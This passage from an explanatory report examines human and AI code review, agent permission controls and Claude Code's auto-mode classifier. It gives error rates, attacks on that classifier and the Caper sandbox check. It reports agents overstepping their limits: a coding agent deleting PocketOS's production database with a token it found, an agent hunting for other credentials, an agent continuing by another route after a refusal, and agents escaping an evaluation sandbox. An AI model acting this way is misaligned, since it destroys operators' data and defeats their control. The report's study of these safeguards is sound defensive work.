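| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Only a silent approval, without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

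The share of pull requests approved silently stayed the same, but for every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 at the end. On these percentages, pull requests with human comments rose from 39 to about 65, silent approvals from 50 to about 155, and pull requests that no person reviewed from 11 to about 99. There were also one and a half times as many reviewers, so the average reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before and silently approved about twice as many. He et al. found the same pattern for the median reviewer. People seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful reading, and the additional changes got a quick approval or no human review.

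Careful review also remained slow. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of changes with a commented review took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company's figure for all changes recovered because more of them skipped commented review.

### Two readings of a flat revert rate

The share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, when it should have risen if people were missing more faults. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than a new feature.

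Human review may have been adding little. An approval without comments doesn't change the code, and half of all pull requests received nothing more than that even before the increase. Losing some of those approvals might do almost no harm, unless authors take more care when they expect someone to read their code.

The other reading is that the harm is slow to appear. A team reverts a change when somebody notices the fault soon enough to undo the change cleanly. The shop's lost gift cards would go unnoticed until the end of the month, and payment code that agents have patched in five inconsistent ways may never cause a revert. A possible sign of trouble in the company's records is that bug-fix pull requests per developer rose an estimated 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they can't tell whether those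 fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

The spread of AI review complicates both readings, because AI reviewers may have caught some of the problems that people no longer caught. The flat revert rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality at a company with this mix of checks. But reverts don't measure design or shared knowledge, which a team loses when people stop reading the code.

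### Thinner reading in open-source projects

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for the same change in open-source AI projects. They compared early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026, using data from 224 organisations, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter.

The share of changes that a person reviewed held steady, unlike at the company. It stayed at about 80% for pull requests with no sign of AI use. It was typically 8.1 points lower for those with traceable AI use, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. The share did fall for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. It went from about half in early 2024 to less than 30% later, or to about 40% if the comparison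 includes only projects active throughout.

By June 2026, the number of human comments per 1,000 changed lines had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with traceable AI use and to 46% for the others. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code. If reviewers had written as many comments as before, the rate would have fallen to about 35%, so they may be commenting nearly as much as they used to. Comments are a crude measure of attention, though, since automatic tools now fix many small faults that people used to point out.

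### From written code to released software

If human effort is limited at the later stages, finished output should rise much less than coding speed. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports this pattern in data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

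| What they counted | Increase after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3-fold |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8-fold |
| Pull requests | 2.5-fold |
| Projects worked on | 1.5-fold |
| Releases | 1.3-fold |

Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the last figure includes no effect from agents that work alone, because they can't release software directly.

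Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This number measures how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and a value well below 1 means poorly. Suppose code X and human effort H matter equally at some stage, and both start at 1. The type of formula they use then gives:

output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

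An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If H stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. Doubling both inputs doubles the output.

Besides reviewing code, people still have to decide what to build, try it on users and prepare the release. The 1.3-fold figure may understate the gain because it counts releases without measuring how much each one contains. But Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces they examined, while total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. A team that clears its review queue may next run short of things worth building.

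### What happens to design and shared knowledge

Newman and colleagues asked reviewers what had changed. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and received 2,590 survey responses in July and August 2026. About 320 people answered the questions on how the purpose of review had changed.

Judging design has become a larger part of code review. Of those respondents, 71% said their reviews now focused more on matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this, because tools had already removed the small faults. Others had too much code to review it in more detail. Agents also add things nobody requested. One reviewer often asks authors whether they meant to include something, and often they didn't. Another described an agent's fix that solved its own problem but broke the way people normally view their mail. The team noticed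 this only after the merge.

Review spreads less knowledge than it used to. Respondents agreed that it felt less like mentoring (62% agreed, 19% disagreed) and that it had become less useful for learning new ways to code (50% agreed, 28% disagreed). One interviewee no longer felt like a teacher, but "just a pass through back to these LLMs". Respondents were split on whether review had become less useful for maintaining their understanding of the whole program.

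The author may not understand the change either. In the survey, 49% of respondents said that authors were unable to explain a change more often than before AI, while 26% said this happened less often. When a person wrote the code and a colleague read it, usually both understood it, but if a reviewer approves an agent's change without comment, possibly nobody understands it. The survey measures opinions and had a response rate of about 9%, but reviewers are well placed to know whether anyone could answer their questions.

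### How well AI reviewers do

Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each pull request contained a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and the rest were found later. Each AI reviewer received the code as it stood at the time, with no hint that it contained a bug, and ranked its findings by severity. It succeeded if one of its top five findings described the bug.

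Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, at an average cost of $2.97 and in about ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent would together catch 82.1% of the bugs, because people caught 50% and the agent caught 64.2% of the rest. The 50% reflects how the researchers chose the bugs and isn't an estimate of how many bugs reviewers catch in general. The 82.1% also depends on people reading just as carefully when an agent has already reviewed the change. The rise in silent approvals gives some reason to doubt that they do.

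AI reviewers did worse on pull requests that were large, mixed several kinds of change, or fixed bugs, as the shop's did. They also struggled to find bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines. Such bugs were more common in two large private code collections at one company, where detection dropped by up to 25.5%. People were better than the agents at spotting maintainability problems but worse at spotting severe bugs. This suggests leaving more of the bug-hunting to agents and more of the design to people.

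The results in Pereira, Sinha and colleagues' *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) look much worse. The best systems found about a third of the known bugs, and the commercial tool Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. Most of the difference probably comes from the models. GPT-5-mini, which was tested in both studies, found 33.7% of the bugs in *CR-Bench-v2* when it could revise its own review, and 33.4% of the bugs that had escaped human review in Yang and colleagues' test. The bugs in *CR-Bench-v2* had also escaped review, so the two tests seem about equally hard, and newer models do much better on them. Pereira and colleagues concluded that agents should assist reviewers and not decide what to merge, but they based that advice on models that are now old.

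False alarms are a better reason for caution. Every pull request in Yang and colleagues' test contained a bug, so the test can't show how often an agent objects to good code. Opus 5 averaged about six findings per review, so a gate that blocked a change on any finding would let few changes through. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* examined how developers responded to CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, and put false positives at 35.8% of the issues CodeRabbit raised.

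A reviewer that finds more bugs can also raise many more false alarms. In tests described in *OpenCodeReview* (2026), two versions of Claude Code's reviewer found 23% to 29% of the known problems, but only 7% to 8% of their comments matched one. The OpenCodeReview tool found 12% to 20%, and 25% to 38% of its comments matched. These figures exaggerate the false alarms, because correct comments about problems missing from the list were counted as false alarms. How sensible a reviewer's comments sound is also a poor basis for choosing one. Pereira and colleagues rated 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, even though it missed more than 90% of the known bugs.

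It is less clear that AI reviews improve people's own reviews. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study, done with earlier models, in which experts who received an AI review found more minor issues but no more serious ones, and saved no time. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, but 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. People who used AI for review also had slightly more trouble keeping up with the volume than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to it.

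### Spending scarce attention

Suppose the shop's agents produce 100 changes a week. Reading each one properly takes half an hour, or 50 hours in all, and the programmers have ten. They could give every change six minutes, which is how a team ends up with silent approvals. Or they could divide the time like this:

| What people examine | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Specifications and examples, before the agents start | 2 |
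| The ten riskiest changes | 5 |
| Findings that the builder and the verifier still dispute | 1.5 |
| Three changes picked at random from the rest | 1.5 |

**Specifications** come first because an error in one affects every change built on it, and only people can say what the shop wants. Newman and colleagues' respondents also favoured work done before review. When asked for the two most helpful practices they had seen, 27% chose having authors review their own changes first, and 26% chose giving reviewers more context about the author's intent. When an agent writes the code, the person who gave it the task is responsible for both.

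**Risky changes** need a rule that identifies them, because busy reviewers are poor at guessing which they are. In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers, 68% said reviewers didn't consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny. The survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review (Kerner 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*). CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, would send changes to payments, permissions, database structure and shared interfaces to an engineer who owns that area, whoever wrote them. The shop can apply most of this rule automatically by checking which files a change touches. It should also have agents split large changes, since both people and AI reviewers find fewer bugs in them.

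**Disputed findings** are the only part of an AI reviewer's output that a person needs to read. At six findings per change, the shop would receive 600 a week, and if a third were false alarms, that would be 200 false alarms. The builder can fix the findings it accepts and dispute the others with evidence, such as a passing test or a line of the specification. A person then decides only the cases where the builder and reviewer still disagree. Many of these disagreements will come from gaps in the specification, so the decision belongs there too.

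Reading a **random sample** of the changes that would otherwise go unread shows the shop what it is missing. If a share q of those changes is bad, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one bad change is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. A shop that samples three changes a week reads 39 in a quarter. If 4% of the changes are bad, the chance that those 39 include a bad one is 80%. If the reader would notice only half of the bad ones, the chance of finding one is 55%. Sampling at this rate is enough to notice a serious decline within a few months, but not to catch individual faults.

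Sampling can check whether people understand the code, as well as the code itself. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for companies that develop advanced AI. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain, without AI's help, what it does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. If they can't, the company pauses any release that depends on it until they can. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of exposing at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. Nobody has tried the scheme yet. The shop could easily run a small version by having someone explain the refund code to a colleague once a month with the agent switched off.

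### Who answers for code nobody read

Engineers and their managers don't agree on who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. In the LeadDev survey, 48% of respondents chose the person who requested the change, and 14% chose the person who approved it.

The law doesn't settle who is responsible when code that no person reviewed fails, according to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*. Its example is StrongDM, which sells access-control software that no person reviews. If a subtle error let an intruder in, responsibility might fall on the engineers who designed the process, the AI company whose model wrote the code, or the company that sold the product. A customer who asks how StrongDM built the software can get a truthful answer and still be unable to judge it, because there is no standard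 for what score in simulated scenarios is good enough. Software contracts still carry much the same disclaimers as when people read every line. The essay suggests warranties tied to test coverage or to the accuracy of the simulated services, but when it was written, no vendor had offered one and insurers had no category for the risk.

Some organisations require a person to review every change. Newman and colleagues cite such rules from the security group OWASP and the Debian project, whose stated reasons are security and the need for human responsibility. These rules ensure that each change has a named reviewer, but the reviewer can comply by approving it without comment. Bodkin and colleagues cite the idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they could neither understand nor control. A reviewer who has to approve twice as many changes in the same working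 week is close to that position.

Holding someone responsible is fairer and more useful when they could have acted differently. Bodkin and colleagues assign responsibility to whoever directed the work and accepted the result, however much of it AI did. This fits the survey's most popular answer, but some requesters can't judge the work they asked for. At the shop, the one-line ticket about double charges might come from someone in customer service. The engineer who owns the payment code should accept the specification, choose the checks, and have the authority to refuse the change. The manager who decided that some kinds of changes could be merged without anyone reading them should answer for that decision.

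Gill says most of CodeRabbit's low-risk changes ship without human review. CodeRabbit keeps a record of defects for every engineer, and anyone who releases risky work unreviewed must have a person check their changes until that record gets better. This gives engineers a reason to classify changes honestly, though it could also tempt them to hide defects.

The shop needs to record who requested each unread change, which specification applied, which checks it passed and whose rule let it merge. When a customer complains about a missing gift card, the shop can then check whether the specification left out repeat purchases, the tests failed to cover them, or the rule treated a payment change as low-risk. The shop owes the customer the second card in any case, but it can use the record to identify who has to fix what.

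## Checking actions before they run

Code review comes too late to stop actions an agent takes while it is still working, and some of those actions don't appear in the pull request. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, deleted the company's production (live) database with a single request to its hosting provider, Railway.

### The PocketOS deletion

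The company's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when a credential didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. An access token lets a program act with its owner's authority. Crane had created this one to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to erase the recent backups too.

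Crane published the post on 25 April, according to Jacobs in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, and dated the deletion to the previous afternoon. When Crane wrote it, about 30 hours after the loss, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and rebuilding newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Accounts based on the post, such as the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, mention the lost data but not its recovery. Railway recovered all of it, according to Abdelwahab, writing on the company's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* says this took two days. The lasting harm was therefore the disruption, which began on a Saturday morning, when customers were arriving to collect cars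 and PocketOS had no record of their bookings.

A check or limit at any of the first five points below could have stopped the deletion. The last two would have made it easy to undo.

| Point | What happened | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the token | The agent could read the file that contained it | Keeping production credentials off the agent's machine |
| Creating the token | It gave access to the whole account | A token for staging only |
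| Leaving staging | The agent could contact Railway's live systems | Blocking that connection |
| Running the command | Nothing held it back | A rule, a classifier or a person |
| Receiving the request | Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation | A confirmation that the agent can't complete, such as a code sent to a phone |
| Undoing the deletion | Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo it, but a direct request did not | The same delay for both, which Railway has since added |
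| Restoring a backup | The recent backups vanished from view along with the volume | A copy under a separate account |

Crane and Railway disagree about whether users could limit what a Railway token could do. Crane says nobody could, while Railway's Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the page for creating them didn't make the choice clear. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one project or environment, but no ordinary token limited to one kind of operation. A token for managing the live system's domains might therefore still have been able to delete that system's database.

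The lack of an undo was publicly known. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April. A Railway employee replies that deletions requested this way are immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applies only to the dashboard.

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. This "confession" is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a model asked to explain a mistake will write a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. But Crane says the listed rules match Cursor's standard instructions and the project's own, which included a ban on unrequested destructive commands. Those rules were written instructions to the model, and no program enforced them.

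### Permissions, isolation and fixed rules

Teams have five main ways to control what an agent does, roughly from strongest to weakest: narrow its permissions, isolate it, apply fixed rules to its commands, have a model judge each command, or ask a person. The first three don't depend on the judgment of a model or a person at the moment the agent acts.

**Narrow permissions** limit the damage even if every later check fails. The online shop could give its refund script a key that can't refund more than the original charge or pay out more than $2,000 a day. A faulty script could then lose at most $2,000 before someone looked at it the next morning. Most of the difficulty is in the setup, because somebody has to work out what each task needs and the payment provider has to offer such limits. The agent also gets stuck when a task needs a permission that nobody foresaw.

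In practice, an agent's permissions include every credential it can find. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error during a task and began searching settings files for other tokens. The team running the agent therefore has to control the credentials on the agent's machine as well as those it gives the agent directly.

**Isolation** puts the agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files it can change and which computers it can contact. Inside those limits, it can work without asking for permission. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. However, sandboxes need maintenance because a team has to configure each new capability, and they remove network access that some tasks need.

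A sandbox also belongs to the trusted base. Anthropic says that many of its most surprising security failures have occurred in containment, which means limiting what an agent can do. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that some of these failures involved connections the sandbox was meant to allow, and that Anthropic revised its designs. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so teams need to test that their isolation holds. The shop could start by trying to open the live database from inside the sandbox and confirming that the attempt fails.

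**Fixed rules** allow or refuse commands that match a pattern. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how engineers at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, refuse commands that delete a folder and everything in it. Such a rule takes almost no time to run and always gives the same answer. But people have to keep the lists of patterns up to date, which an engineering manager at Garner Health told Vorwerck was tedious.

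The text of a command often doesn't show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a common command for removing temporary files. A file in the project defines what the command deletes. In one project that might be a folder of temporary files, but in another it might be the source code and its whole history, so a rule that allows "make clean" allows both deletions.

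Rules can also be so broad that they limit almost nothing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June, about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, and a Python program can do almost anything.

### How auto mode works

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Auto mode gives this job to a classifier, a second model that decides whether each action may proceed. It became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026. Each action goes through the following steps:

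1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run without a check. So do commands that match a narrow rule set by the user, such as one that allows a code formatter. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to permit arbitrary programs.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because the team can review and reverse them using the project's version history.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The first stage answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
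4. If the first stage objects, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. It compares the action with more than twenty rules about what to block, then with a short list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for.
5. If the second stage also objects, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and a person has to decide. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, the session ends.

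The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It removes the results because they may contain prompt injections, instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or file. A separate program scans incoming material for prompt injections and adds a warning for the agent if it finds any.

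Leaving out the results can remove information needed to check an action. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel "my job", and the agent looks up the running jobs and proposes to cancel number 123. The classifier can't tell who owns that job, because the owner's name appeared only in the search results.

### What its error rates mean in use

Anthropic published its first results in March 2026. On 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. To measure false acceptances, the company collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them (about nine) through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

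Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. At these rates, the check lets through about 3 dangerous actions (17% of 20) and blocks about 40 harmless ones (0.4% of 9,980), so roughly seven in ten blocks are false alarms. The share of dangerous actions among those that run falls from one in 500 to about one in 2,900.

The first stage alone would be safer. Its false acceptance rate on the same 52 cases was 6.6%, so only about one of the 20 dangerous actions would pass. But it would also block 8.5% of the harmless actions, or about 850, and a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. The expected-cost rule might still favour using the first stage alone for actions that could do very expensive damage.

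In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic says it has found no change to the classifier's instructions that fixes this without doing more harm than good.

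The classifier has also had successes inside the company. When someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the account, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

### What people do with approval prompts

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on how well people do the same job. To measure this, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured, and approving the prompt did no harm.

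The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier stopped 937, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. Of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, the testers caught 6, or about 5%. Requiring both a tester and the classifier to approve each command would therefore have stopped 943, barely more than the classifier stopped alone.

The share of dangerous commands that people stopped also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after they had seen at least 50 prompts. This is approval fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

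In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is not very informative, because most commands are harmless. If 20 in 10,000 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected only to danger would approve 99.8%. Users' responses to plans are more informative, since they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. They may often reject a plan simply because they want something different, but the rejections at least suggest that they read the plans.

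Other evidence points to fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the way users approved actions contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions ran under automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. Some reports involved both problems. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, since they may reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline.

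Developers who review an agent's code carefully aren't necessarily careful about approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance.

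Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after controlling for how much and how long people had used agents. These are self-reports from an unrepresentative sample, so the exact percentages matter less than the lack of any sign that awareness helps.

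Careful human review also takes a lot of time. If the shop's agents ask for approval 200 times a day and each review takes 30 seconds, somebody spends 100 minutes a day on it.

### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic designed the study, owns the product that did well in it, and benefits when customers let agents run longer. The testers worked on artificial projects, so a destructive command would not have harmed them. A programmer working on the shop's live orders database might be more alert. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which probably makes them easier for a classifier to catch than an action that goes only slightly beyond the request.

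Even so, these weaknesses would have to be very large to reverse the gap between 13.6% and 89%. The study is good evidence that a classifier does better than a person answering a long series of routine prompts. It doesn't test a person making one important decision with time to think. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure by hand.

The company's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work.

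Anthropic also commissioned tests of deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. None of Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts at prompt injection succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks turned off, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the test shows little about what the classifier adds.

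In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement of the same title, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Willison wants independent confirmation of the prompt injection results, and would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Rehberger published *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, which reports an attack on auto mode that succeeded in three of five runs. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but even one success shows that an attack is possible despite the result of zero in 720.

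### Independent tests and unstated limits

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on requests that leave the agent's limits unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the researchers assumed the user had authorised.

Part of the problem was that 36.8% of actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which the classifier never checks. For instance, when agents didn't have a command for cleaning up old files, they often edited the files that recorded them instead. Of the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose difficult requests.

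*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports November tests of newer versions of three products on the same requests. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 forbidden actions and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones. The checkers in OpenAI's Codex and in Qwen Code approved more of the forbidden actions. On these samples, none of the three was significantly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one.

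The researchers then looked at what information the checkers had. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but this limit isn't in the request. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers added one sentence to each request to state the limits, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

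| Checker | Forbidden actions approved: before | After | Permitted actions blocked: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(The "before" figures come from a second judgment of the same actions, which is why Claude Code's differ from those above.)

The sentence stating the limits also changed what the agents did. When they repeated the tasks with it, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. Claude Code left the system in the right final state in 94% of its tasks, up from 25%.

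The requirement gap also applies to actions. Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, so sentences written in practice would be less complete. But the shop could easily write that the agent may refund only duplicate charges made since 1 March for the same order number.

Using a stronger model did not remove the need to state the limits. When the researchers replaced Claude Code's classifier with Claude Opus 5.5, it approved only one of the 24 forbidden actions, down from ten. But approvals fell because Opus 5.5 refused to answer every time a case reached the second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no answer. On another set of 224 permitted actions, Opus 5.5 wrongly rejected 134, up from 23 with the original classifier.

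Even with clear rules, checkers still missed some actions they should have blocked. A checker that can't read earlier results, for example, can't tell who owns job 123. Codex's checker sometimes concluded that an action probably wasn't authorised but approved it anyway because the possible damage seemed limited. The check on the shop's refunds should reject any unauthorised refund, whatever its size.

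### Running the command in a copy first

Caper, a system that Wu, Chen and colleagues built, runs a command to find out what it does instead of predicting its effects. Caper saves the state of the agent's workspace, runs the command there with the network disconnected, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which computers it tried to contact. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them; otherwise, it restores the saved state and gives the agent the reason.

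The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks under auto mode and in 6.9% when Caper replaced auto mode's classifier. Caper blocked 2% of the harmless twins. On a more varied set of 682 tasks, Caper reduced the share that ended in harm from 14.8% to 10%. These tests ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so Anthropic's own model might do better. However, no model can detect a tool's hidden behavior from a command that only names the tool.

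Observing the effects also worked much better than predicting them. In Caper's standard version, the verifier blocked 1% of the harmless twins. When the same model had to predict the effects from the command and the files it used, it prevented slightly more harm but blocked 61.8% of the twins because it couldn't confirm they were safe.

The sandbox run and its report added little time or expense in these tests. Approval took about three seconds per command with or without the report, and running the command in the sandbox added half a second when the verifier approved it. The cost per task rose from 1.7 cents to 1.9. A command that normally takes an hour or needs the internet would be harder to handle.

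The timing of the check also matters. Another system, YoloFS, showed the agent a summary of its changes after each command and left it to undo any damage. Harm remained in 35.3% of the 102 dangerous tasks. The more varied tasks ended in harm slightly more often with YoloFS (21.2%) than with no approval system (19.7%), partly because undoing changes can't recall a password that has already been sent. As with Simplex, restoring an earlier state works only if there is still a safe state to return to.

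Caper has the same limit, which is why it disconnects the network. The PocketOS request would have appeared in its report as an attempt to contact Railway. But a copy of the workspace can't show what Railway's servers would do with the request, so the verifier would still have had to work out that it would delete the live database. A malicious program could also detect that it was running in a test and do nothing harmful until later. Wu, Chen and colleagues didn't test such attacks.

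### Decisions worth a person's attention

Human approval is the weakest of the five controls when it means answering hundreds of prompts, but people can do better with fewer decisions and more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts show only the raw command on a single line, and describes approving a whole plan as one alternative to approving every step. The survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues offers some support for showing more information. Developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without careful review.

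The usual prompt for the refund script would show the command "python3 refund.py" for approval. A better one would show that the script will pay $14,200 to 312 customers, that nobody can reverse the payments, and that two customers are on the list twice. A program can calculate all of this from the shop's records before the script runs. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

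A refusal needs to cover the goal as well as the command. One person interviewed for that study refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit they had tried to set. If the shop refuses a refund because the customer list is wrong, it should suspend the script's payment key until someone corrects the list.

Companies that use auto mode reserve some decisions for people. In Vorwerck's account, which Anthropic published to promote the feature, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each action by hand when a session can change live infrastructure. At Garner Health, the engineering manager doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Both kinds of action are hard to undo and rare enough for a person to read each one properly.

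## Deciding when an agent needs less checking

The online shop found three bad changes among the first 200 from its agent. Suppose the next 200 all turn out well. The shop would like to stop paying for some of its checks, so it has to work out how much it can conclude from 200 good changes in a row.

### The rule of three

If each change has an independent chance p of being bad, the chance that n changes in a row are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 5%, 200 good changes in a row would happen about once in 28,000 attempts, so the shop can rule that rate out. At 0.5%, they would happen 37% of the time, so it can't rule out 0.5%. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance, which means finding the p for which

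(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. For the shop's 200 good changes, the bound is about 1.5%. The true rate may be far lower, but 200 changes are too few to establish that.

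| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials | Time at 40 changes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 7.5 days |
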